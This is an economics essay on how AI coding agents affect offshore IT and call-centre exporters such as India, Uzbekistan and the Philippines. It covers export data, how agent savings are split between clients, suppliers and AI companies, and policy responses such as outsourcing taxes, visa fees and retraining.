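Fear of AI may slow hiring too. *AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different*, from the Indian research institute ICRIER, argues that predictions of job losses make employers cautious, which helps cause those losses.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, a comparison across countries, found no statistically significant rise in unemployment linked to AI exposure since language models spread in late 2022. This result is tentative, and unemployment is a poor measure in countries where few people can afford to be without work. A programmer who loses a job and starts driving for a ride-hailing app still counts as employed. EGROW Foundation, another Indian research organisation, cites an estimate that 72% of India's workforce is informal.

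### Is it too late for new exporters?

Uzbekistan is a useful test because it began exporting IT services on a large scale only recently. If AI had already closed the market to newcomers, the country's exports should have stalled as agents improved. The figures below cover members of IT Park, a government programme that gives technology companies tax breaks. The annual totals come from the National Statistics Committee's *Service export volume of IT Park participants*.

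| Period | Exports | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $276m | – |
| 2023 | $333m | 21% |
| 2024 | $455m | 36% |
| 2025 | $728m | 60% |
| First half of 2026 | $392.5m | 30% |

Newcomers can therefore still break into exporting services. North America receives 54% of IT Park members' exports, according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *IT Park Members' Export Geography Reaches 102 Countries*, so Uzbek firms are winning business in the market where companies have had the most access to coding agents. Exports have also grown far from the capital, rising in the Samarkand region from about $25,000 in 2022 to $21 million in 2025.

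But growth has slowed sharply. The National Statistics Committee reports that exports in the first half of 2026 were $90.3 million higher than a year earlier. That implies exports of about $302 million in the first half of 2025, $426 million in the second half, and $392 million in the first half of 2026, an 8% drop from the previous half-year. Some of the drop may be seasonal.

The growth rates also exaggerate how much new business Uzbekistan has won. When an existing exporter joins IT Park, its sales enter the total even if they haven't changed. IT Park says about 100 export-oriented companies a month joined in early 2026. The programme is also advising members to prepare for future export requirements, which gives them a reason to look for foreign customers or to record more of their sales as exports.

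Like Persistent and Coforge, a newcomer can grow in a shrinking market because it has few old contracts to reprice. India's software exports rose by about $17 billion in FY26, more than 60 times the increase in Uzbekistan's in 2025. All of Uzbekistan's growth could therefore come from work whose loss would barely affect larger exporters' sales.

Uzbekistan also hasn't followed the usual order. Among the companies that joined IT Park in the first half of 2026, 76% provide IT services and only 19% do business process work. Focusing on IT may be sensible now that India's business process exports have stopped growing, but it leaves fewer openings for people without technical training.

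Uzbekistan's government wants IT exports to reach $5 billion by 2030, according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan to Boost IT Exports to $5 Billion by 2030*. That would require growth of 47% a year from the 2025 figure. At the latest rate of 30%, exports would reach about $2.7 billion. The target may use a broader measure than IT Park's export figures, since the trade site Outsource Accelerator reports technology exports of more than $900 million for 2024, twice the IT Park figure.

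Even a successful export industry would employ relatively few people. If each worker brought in $20,100 a year, as much as a Philippine contact-centre worker, Uzbekistan's 2025 exports would support about 36,000 jobs. Exports of $5 billion would support about 250,000, in a country of roughly 38 million people.

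## Who receives the money that agents save?

Clients are getting most of the money that agents save on existing offshore work, because Indian IT firms compete hard for contracts. The firms' profit margins have changed little, and the savings come mainly out of wages. AI companies can also take a large share, because an agent costs about the same in Bengaluru as in Boston, while the engineering wages it saves are much lower in Bengaluru.

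### Where does $100 of offshore work go?

According to the brokerage site share.market, TCS spent 58.1% of its FY26 revenue on staff and 16.9% on other costs, leaving about 25% as operating profit. If an American client buys $100 of work from a supplier with the same cost shares, about $58 goes to staff, $17 goes to other costs and $25 is the supplier's operating profit. Suppose agents do part of the work and the supplier's wage bill falls by $18, or 31%. The table shows four ways of dividing that $18, assuming that the supplier's staff are all in India and the AI company is foreign.

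| Case | Client pays | Wages | Other costs | AI company | Supplier's profit | India's net receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $100 | $58 | $17 | – | $25 | $100 |
| Suppliers and AI companies both compete | $85 | $40 | $17 | $3 | $25 | $82 |
| Only AI companies compete | $100 | $40 | $17 | $3 | $40 | $97 |
| Only suppliers compete | $98 | $40 | $17 | $16 | $25 | $82 |
| Neither compete | $100 | $40 | $17 | $10 | $33 | $90 |

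When suppliers compete, they can't keep the saving, because a rival with the same agents would win the contract by charging less. They compete less when, for example, only one firm understands the client's old software. If only one AI company has a good enough agent, it can charge nearly as much as the labour the agent replaces. When neither the supplier nor the AI company has rivals, they bargain over the $18 saving and the client gets none of it. Wages fall by the same amount in every case.

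The AI company passes on much of what it receives. It might spend $1.80 of the $3 on computing from a cloud provider, which might spend $1 of that on chips. The AI company would then keep $1.20 for its own costs and profit, and the cloud provider would keep $0.80.

### Who is keeping the savings so far?

The first case, in which everyone competes, is closest to what suppliers describe. On Infosys' *Q4 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Jayesh Sanghrajka told analysts that productivity gains would "get passed back to the client largely" because the market is competitive. TCS gave the same range, 10–15%, for the productivity it gains from AI and the productivity it passes on, which would leave it with nothing extra from existing work. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that clients are also reopening contracts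 before renewal. Suppliers therefore have less time to profit from a gain before they have to share it.

Suppliers' margins are consistent with this. In the September 2026 quarter, operating margins were unchanged at TCS (24%) and Infosys (21%), and rose at HCLTech (to 18.2%) and Wipro (to 16.5%), according to Dhruvaraj. If a supplier's costs fall and its margin stays the same, it earns less profit on the same work. In the example, a supplier that still earns $25 after cutting its price to $85 has a margin of 29%. For the margin to stay at 25%, the price would have to fall to $80 and the profit to $20. The client would then save $20, which is more than the $15 that agents cut from the supplier's costs.

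Suppliers may also be spending part of their gains. Infosys reinvested its savings from efficiency and the weak rupee in AI talent, partnerships and sales, which would hold down its margin even if clients had not taken all the savings. But earlier technology didn't raise TCS's margin either, which stayed between 24.0% and 25.9% from FY17 to FY26 while firms adopted cloud computing and older kinds of automation.

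Suppliers seem to do better on new AI projects. Kashish quotes Sanghrajka as saying that AI work brings better prices. A client buying its first AI project has no earlier price to compare against, as it would when renewing a maintenance contract. Clients can still save a lot on these projects. Infosys reports that modernising three million lines of old code for the car-rental company Hertz cost 60% less than it would have without AI.

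Some suppliers are passing on to clients savings they have not yet made. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, told analysts that rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70–80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices even though chip costs were rising (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts as clients demand more*). A supplier in the example that promised to do the work for $60 would make no profit if its wage bill fell only to $40.

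### What does an agent cost next to an engineer?

Accenture, a consulting and outsourcing company with a large Indian workforce, now pays centrally for only $29 of Claude use per employee per month, and project budgets must cover the rest. Some employees' use had been costing $500–1,000 a month (Cox, 2026, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*). Accenture told Forbes that the $29 was one part of its funding approach and not a firm limit (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). Uber caps spending at $1,500 per employee per month, after using up its AI budget in four months (ITPro).

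The table compares these amounts with three monthly staff costs. The TCS figure of about $2,490 is its yearly revenue per employee, roughly $51,000, multiplied by the share it spends on staff and divided by 12. It includes more expensive employees in clients' countries, so the average in India is lower. The fresher's cost comes from the hypothetical team in the first section, and the American programmer's $12,500 is an assumption. The $856 is what the software company studied by He and colleagues spent per developer on one tool.

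| Monthly AI spending per person | Share of average TCS staff cost | Share of a fresher's cost ($1,250) | Share of an American programmer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29 | 1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $500 | 20% | 40% | 4% |
| $856 | 34% | 68% | 7% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 80% | 8% |
| $1,500 | 60% | 120% | 12% |

Each percentage is also the share of a person's work that the agent must save to pay for itself. An agent that costs $1,000 a month must save 8% of an American programmer's work, but 40% of the average TCS employee's. The AI company therefore receives a larger part of any saving where wages are low.

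The $3 payment in the first table is only about $130 a month for each person on the original team. If the price were $500 a month per person, the AI company would receive about $12 of the $18 saved. At $1,000 it would receive $23, which is more than the saving, so the supplier would be better off without the agent unless the agent saved more labour.

A supplier's total bill depends on how it rations these tools. More than 80,000 Infosys employees work with tools such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, according to AllMind's *Q1 2027 Infosys Ltd Earnings Call*. At $29 a month each, the tools would cost Infosys about $28 million a year, or 0.14% of its $20 billion revenue. At $500 a month each, they would cost $480 million, or 2.4% of revenue. Large customers may get discounts.

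### Does the money leave the exporting country?

Before agents, all of the client's $100 went to India. If suppliers and AI companies both face competition, India receives $85 and sends $3 of it abroad, so its net receipts fall by $18, the same amount by which wages fall. If the supplier keeps the saving, India loses only $3, but the money goes to shareholders, some of whom live abroad, rather than to staff.

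Cheaper AI doesn't help the exporting country when suppliers compete. India is left with $82 whether the AI company charges $3 or $16, because any saving the AI company doesn't take goes to the foreign client. This is one way AI could worsen services exporters' terms of trade.

Much of this shift may never appear in India's import figures. If an American bank buys a coding agent and sends less work to Bengaluru, one American company pays another, so India records lower exports but no AI import. If an Indian supplier buys the agent, balance-of-payments statistics usually group the payment with ordinary software in a broad category such as computer services.

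The national data therefore show little so far. India's software exports were still growing in FY26, so agents had not yet caused an overall fall. The clearest sign of AI imports is that Anthropic's annualised revenue in India doubled in four months, as Business Recorder (2026) reported in February. Anthropic (2026) calls India its second-largest market. Neither source gives a dollar amount, and some of Anthropic's customers there, such as Air India, are not outsourcing firms.

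If India's software exporters spent 3% of their export revenue on foreign AI, the country would import about $6.6 billion of it a year, equal to more than a quarter of its current-account deficit in FY25.

### Are AI companies partners or rivals?

AI companies need firms that already run large clients' systems, and those firms need good models. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it would develop agents with Infosys for telecoms, banking and other industries, days after a new Anthropic tool helped set off a fall in Indian IT shares. In June it agreed to a larger partnership with TCS. TCS will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products on it, such as claims processing for insurers. TCS told analysts that the deal also gives it early access to new models.

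Under the TCS partnership, the company's engineers will add reusable skills to Claude Code, starting with insurance claims and lending advice. If other Claude customers can use these skills, TCS's competitors will have access to some of the industry knowledge that sets it apart.

AI companies have also started selling services themselves. In February, OpenAI enlisted McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to help sell its agents (Kahn, *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, 2026). Three months later, it launched its own services business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from investors including McKinsey and Capgemini (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI guaranteed the investors a return of at least 17.5%. By July, the new company had agreed to make its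 second acquisition (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). Anthropic announced a similar company shortly before OpenAI did, according to CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own*.

These businesses are tiny compared with the Indian firms. OpenAI's started with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consulting firm it was buying, whereas TCS has almost 600,000 staff. They can't take over the maintenance of thousands of banking systems, but they can still influence what clients buy next. OpenAI's engineers work inside the client's company, choose which processes to automate and connect those processes to OpenAI's models. TCS wants at least 1% of its own staff, about 6,000 people, to work in the same way.

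OpenAI's venture can also look for customers among the more than 2,000 businesses that its investment and consulting partners sponsor. According to the trade publication Channel Dive, Peter Bryant of the research firm Omdia still expects AI companies to rely on large consulting and IT firms, since agents are too complex for most clients to install alone. That is plausible while the AI companies have so few engineers, but they can do the most profitable projects themselves and leave the rest to partners.

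### How dependent are suppliers on foreign models?

A supplier with a fixed-price contract bears the risk that AI will become more expensive. In the earlier maintenance example, a supplier charging $75 per ticket made a profit of $128,000 a year after paying $40,000 for agents. If its AI bill tripled, its profit would fall to $48,000. Bills can rise even if list prices don't. GitHub's move from a flat subscription to charging by the token (the small unit of text that models process) has sharply raised some companies' costs (404 Media).

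The risk grows with the number of agents. TCS's chairman expects the company to have as many AI agents as employees within three years, according to Business Today's *TCS could soon have as many AI agents as employees* (2026). If each agent cost $500 a month, TCS would pay about $3.6 billion a year, half its current operating profit.

Suppliers can also lose access to a model if a government cuts it off, even when its owner wants to sell it. American export controls, for example, interrupted the Center for AI Safety's test of Claude Fable 5. A supplier that had built its service around one model would have to retest everything on another.

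Competition among AI companies limits these risks. Infosys has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and TCS expects most clients to use several models, with cheaper or older ones for some tasks. Accenture told Fortune (2026) that sending each task to the cheapest suitable model can cost about a sixth as much as using only the most advanced models. One of its internal platforms processes about 8.7 trillion tokens a week. Assuming the most advanced models cost $1 per million tokens, that platform's weekly bill would fall from $8.7 million to about $1.5 million.

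Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give suppliers more protection because their developers can't raise the price of a copy that a supplier already has, or switch it off. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight model is about six months behind. That delay matters little for correcting invoice dates, but some American banks may refuse to let a supplier use a Chinese model on their systems. TCS is also working with the French company Mistral on custom models, which would make it less dependent on American companies but not on foreign companies overall.

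Open-weight models still have to run on computers, and most of the largest computers are outside the outsourcing economies. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their global dataset in March 2025, and China 15%. These shares are approximate because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total.

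TCS plans to invest $6.5 billion in AI data centres in India, according to a 2025 *Earnings call transcript*. The company intends to provide space and power to customers, including large cloud companies. Payments for rent and electricity would then stay in India, but payments for chips and to use closed models would mostly still go abroad.

Buyers in poorer countries also gain from cheaper software. Indian customers bought about $69 billion of the industry's output in FY26, including some hardware. If prices fell by 15%, they would save at most $10 billion on what they already buy, while foreign clients would save about $37 billion. These figures exclude software that small Indian businesses could afford for the first time, which might be worth more.

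## How are governments responding?

American politicians and regulators have proposed restricting offshore call centres and taxing outsourcing. The one measure that took effect, a $100,000 visa fee, is now on hold. Most of the proposals would raise the cost of foreign workers but not of AI agents, so they could speed up automation instead of bringing jobs back to the United States. Exporting countries have mainly responded with growth targets, subsidies and training, and they have few ways to tax the foreign companies that benefit.

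### Would call-centre rules bring jobs back to America?

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would require employers with at least 50 call-centre staff to give the government 120 days' notice before moving 30% or more of a centre's work abroad. The employer would then go on a public list for up to five years and lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. The list would not include companies that already use call centres in Manila, or companies that close an American centre and give the work to AI.

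The bill would require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI or with someone abroad, and to transfer the customer to a person in the United States on request. PolicySoup's *S. 2495 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still in committee in June 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

In March 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone, cable and satellite companies, proposed a cap on the share of customer calls that these companies handle abroad. In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), the FCC asks whether 30% would be right. Staff abroad would have to be proficient in American English, and only call centres in the United States could handle passwords and bank details. The period for replies ended on 22 June, and a final rule would need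 another vote.

Suppose a phone company handles a million calls a year, 700,000 of them in Manila at $5 each. To meet a 30% cap on offshore calls, it must move 400,000 calls out of Manila, where they cost $2 million. American staff at $20 a call would cost $8 million. An AI agent at $8 a call would cost $3.2 million, which was too expensive to replace the workers in Manila before the cap but is $4.8 million cheaper than hiring Americans.

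The FCC's document mentions AI only when it invites alternative approaches, and doesn't explain how to count calls that an AI agent answers. If those calls count as domestic, a company could handle 30% of its calls in Manila and give the rest to AI. It would need American staff only for sensitive transactions and for callers routed to Manila who ask for a transfer.

AnswerConnect told the FCC that most businesses would turn to AI, according to CX Dive. The company sells human answering services, so it has an interest in that argument, but the main American call-centre union also wants protection against AI. It wants customers to have a right to reach a human representative, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*.

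Such a right could greatly affect companies' costs. If a tenth of callers to Manila asked for an American, the average call would cost $7, including the transfers. An AI agent that costs $2 a call would also average $7 if a quarter of its callers asked for a person. In AnswerConnect's survey of 6,000 adults, 83% preferred talking to a human. The Senate bill would therefore give companies less reason to automate than the FCC's cap would, because the bill's right to a transfer also applies to AI.

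Five industry groups believe the FCC lacks the authority to impose the cap, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026). Some jobs may return without a rule. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman welcomed the cable company Charter's plan to bring home an acquired company's call-centre jobs.

### What would a tax on outsourcing do?

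The *HIRE Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would tax American businesses 25% on payments to foreigners for work that directly or indirectly benefits American consumers. Businesses could not deduct the payments or the tax from their taxable profits. The revenue would fund retraining and apprenticeships in the United States.

The lost deduction adds substantially to the burden of the tax. In the first section's example, an Indian team costs the client $400,000 a year and a comparable American team costs $1.2 million. Under the bill, the client would pay $500,000 for the Indian team, including the tax, and could deduct none of it. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, that is equivalent to about $633,000 of deductible spending.

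Even with the tax, the Indian team would cost little more than half as much as the American one, so the client would have no reason to bring the jobs home. But payments to an American AI company would not incur the tax and would remain deductible. Agents that could do the whole team's work would therefore be worth up to $633,000 to the client, instead of $400,000. The American AI company could raise its prices to capture part of that difference.

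Workers in more expensive countries could lose jobs to Americans. A foreign worker would need to charge less than 63% of an American's rate to stay cheaper. At $65 an hour, a Polish programmer would cost the equivalent of $103, slightly more than an American at $100. The bill also covers freelancers, since it has no minimum payment. An American business that paid someone in Dhaka $200 for a website would owe another $50.

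In 1964, the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found no measurable rise in American farm workers' pay afterwards, partly because growers switched to machines. Software clients could likewise respond to a tax on outsourcing by automating, although the evidence doesn't show how many would.

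The HIRE Act has made little progress. McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025) reports that opponents blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote in the Senate. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2976 (119th) Bill Overview*. Congress is also considering a different HIRE Act, on skilled immigration, which contains no outsourcing tax, and EisnerAmper warns against confusing the two.

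### Does a visa fee keep work in America?

H-1B visas let American employers hire skilled foreigners, and Indian IT firms use them to place staff near clients. President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions in September 2025. According to AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, later guidance limited the fee to people outside the United States. One federal court upheld the fee in December, but another struck it down in June 2026. Trump extended the fee in September, but a third court blocked it on the 30th and the government suspended it.

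The government has also proposed a $103,265 fee on all H-1B visa petitions subject to the yearly limit. Unlike the first fee, it would apply to many foreign students already in the country.

Over a three-year visa, $100,000 adds about $17 to the cost of each hour worked. It also makes offshore projects more expensive to coordinate. If the offshore project in the second section needed one new visa holder, its coordination costs would rise from $250,000 to $350,000, and it would need at least 5,830 hours of work to be worth sending abroad, instead of 4,170.

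An employer can avoid the fee by keeping all the work in India. The economist Britta Glennon found that when earlier visa limits stopped American multinationals from bringing in foreign workers, they hired more abroad, especially in India, China and Canada. So the fee might increase offshore employment, particularly at GCCs, even as it makes small outsourced projects less attractive.

### India's plan leaves a large gap

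In its February 2026 roadmap, India's NITI Aayog sets a target of $750–850 billion in technology-services revenue by 2035, up from about $265 billion. It currently expects revenue to reach $500–580 billion, which already includes $100–120 billion from new business such as AI agents, software products and data centres. The remaining $250–300 billion needed to meet the target has no identified source.

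The roadmap recommends trade missions to Japan, the Middle East and Germany, and a single application process for company permits. The missions could reduce the industry's dependence on American clients, but they don't address the falling price of its existing work. The council that advised on the roadmap included Nasscom and executives from Tech Mahindra, Persistent and Genpact. These members know the industry well but also benefit from policies that support it.

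NITI Aayog also wants companies to aim for efficiency gains of at least 70%. If that means 70% fewer hours for the same work, staff hours would fall by 4–15% even if the industry met its revenue target at today's prices. At the revenue NITI Aayog currently expects, they would fall by 34–43%. Hours would fall less if prices dropped, because each dollar of revenue would then represent more work.

India's government is also subsidising access to AI chips through the IndiaAI Mission, which was approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The subsidy can help Indian companies train their own models, which would reduce their dependence on foreign ones. But outsourcing firms would still have to persuade clients to use those models.

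Electronics factories could employ people who would never have qualified for an IT job. When the Indian government approved a subsidy scheme for electronic components in March 2025, it expected the scheme to create 91,600 direct jobs over its lifetime. India's IT industry added more jobs than that in FY26 alone. The scheme may be good industrial policy, but the factory jobs would not match a software tester's salary.

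### What protection do Philippine and Eastern European workers have?

The Philippine government is resisting the American call-centre proposals, according to the Manila Bulletin editorial *Protect IT-BPM's global edge* (2026). IBPAP and two business groups told the FCC that a cap would raise costs and could worsen service, GMA News reports. IBPAP has also formed a coalition with banks, property developers and investment agencies to find investors outside the United States (Newsbytes.PH, *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market*, 2026).

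The Philippine outsourcing industry has changed its goals as well as its job targets. In Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026), Jack Madrid, IBPAP's outgoing president, describes a shift from adding staff to building AI skills and selling more specialised services. That may protect revenue, but workers who have only answered basic billing questions may not find jobs in those services.

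Philippine legislators have proposed several versions of a Magna Carta for business process outsourcing (BPO) workers. Common provisions include secure employment, better working conditions and protection for union organising. General labour law already provides some of these protections, so much of the benefit would depend on enforcement.

Under existing law, an employer that dismisses staff because of labour-saving technology owes them at least a month's pay for each year of service. A call-centre worker with five years' service would receive at least five months' pay, but could get nothing after resigning. A Magna Carta would help most if it limited floating status and made forced resignations easier to challenge, though it couldn't make a foreign client renew a contract.

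Ukraine's main policy for the sector, Diia City, predates coding agents. Under this legal and tax regime, launched in 2022, staff at participating technology companies pay 5% income tax plus a separate military levy. The companies can also hire people on "gig contracts", which provide paid leave and sick pay without full employment status. Poland offers tax relief for new investments, including some service centres. Both policies make it cheaper to do business in these countries, but neither replaces the income of people who lose work to coding agents.

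### Does retraining lead to jobs?

NITI Aayog proposes a national AI Talent Mission with short courses, certificates and help moving into new occupations. It hopes that retraining and redeployment can protect about 1.5 million jobs. It acknowledges that India's existing training programmes are only weakly linked to hiring, and recommends tying their funding to measurable employment results.

A certificate from India's largest training scheme often doesn't lead to a job. The national auditor reported in December 2025 that only about 41% of people certified through the scheme's short courses and special projects had found placements. Even that figure doesn't measure the scheme's effect, because some of those placed would have found work anyway.

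Studies with comparison groups usually find small gains from training. In a 2017 review of programmes in developing countries, the World Bank economist David McKenzie found that vocational training raised employment by about two percentage points on average. If NITI Aayog's 1.5 million people got the same benefit, about 30,000 more of them would have jobs. Many of the programmes served unemployed young people, though, and experienced engineers might benefit more.

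Longer support can produce larger gains. Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme that gives workers displaced by trade training and extended unemployment benefits. Over ten years, participants earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose applications had failed, although by the end they no longer earned more each year. Few workers in outsourcing economies can afford a long course without similar benefits.

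Employers' training figures need the same scrutiny. A firm may report that it has trained 100,000 people in AI when each has only watched a two-hour video. Useful figures would show how many trainees moved into different jobs, what they earned a year later, and how similar workers without the training fared.

### Who insures a freelancer?

A freelancer who loses clients has no employer to pay severance and usually no unemployment insurance. The Philippine system pays up to two months of benefits to employees who lose their jobs involuntarily, but excludes the self-employed. India's Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, provides for health, accident and old-age schemes for platform workers, but doesn't guarantee them an income when they run out of work.

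An EU directive that member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026 makes it easier for people to claim employee status when a platform controls their work. It applies only to work done in the EU, so it won't help most of the world's freelancers. Even there, freelancers who choose their own clients and set their own prices would probably remain self-employed.

Platforms could collect insurance contributions from clients. Clients spend about $4.1 billion a year on Upwork, judging by the company's figures, so a 1% levy would raise about $41 million. That could replace the roughly $1,230 a year that Liu and colleagues estimated exposed freelancers were losing, but for only about 33,000 people. The insurer would also have to decide whether a freelancer had less work because of AI, because they had raised their prices too far, or because they had taken a month off.

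### Can the country that loses tax the company that gains?

When an Indian supplier buys agents from an American AI company, India can, under most tax treaties, tax the American company's business profits only if that company has a permanent establishment in India, such as an office through which it does business. The company doesn't need one to sell access from servers abroad.

Some governments tax the revenue that digital companies earn from local users or customers. France, Italy and Britain have these digital services taxes, but the American government strongly opposes them. India ended its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, and Canada abandoned its digital services tax that June during trade talks with Washington.

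Even a successful tax would recover very little. In the earlier example of $100 of offshore work, Indian wages fall by $18 and the AI company receives $3. A 3% tax on that $3 would raise nine cents, and the AI company might pass the cost on to its Indian customer. If the American client buys the agent directly, India has no payment to tax.

Negotiators at the United Nations are working on a tax convention that could give countries more power to tax cross-border services. African governments led the push for it, and the United States withdrew from the talks in 2025. Countries that export services could both gain and lose from such taxes. If India spent $6.6 billion a year on foreign AI, a 3% tax would raise about $200 million. But if the countries that buy India's $221 billion of software exports taxed them at the same rate, they would collect $6.6 billion.

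Taxes on AI use could raise more, but the money would go to the government that collected them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue from model use for redistribution. Such a tax in the United States could support displaced Americans, but Congress would have no obligation to share the revenue with workers in Bengaluru. The HIRE Act would tax work done in India and use the money to retrain workers in the United States.

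A transfer between countries would avoid this problem. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any extremely large future profits. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body recommended a global AI fund, mainly to give poorer countries access to computing, data and training. Neither proposal would give workers a right to compensation. A fund that replaced lost wages would need far more money, and its members would have to agree on how much of each country's loss AI had caused.
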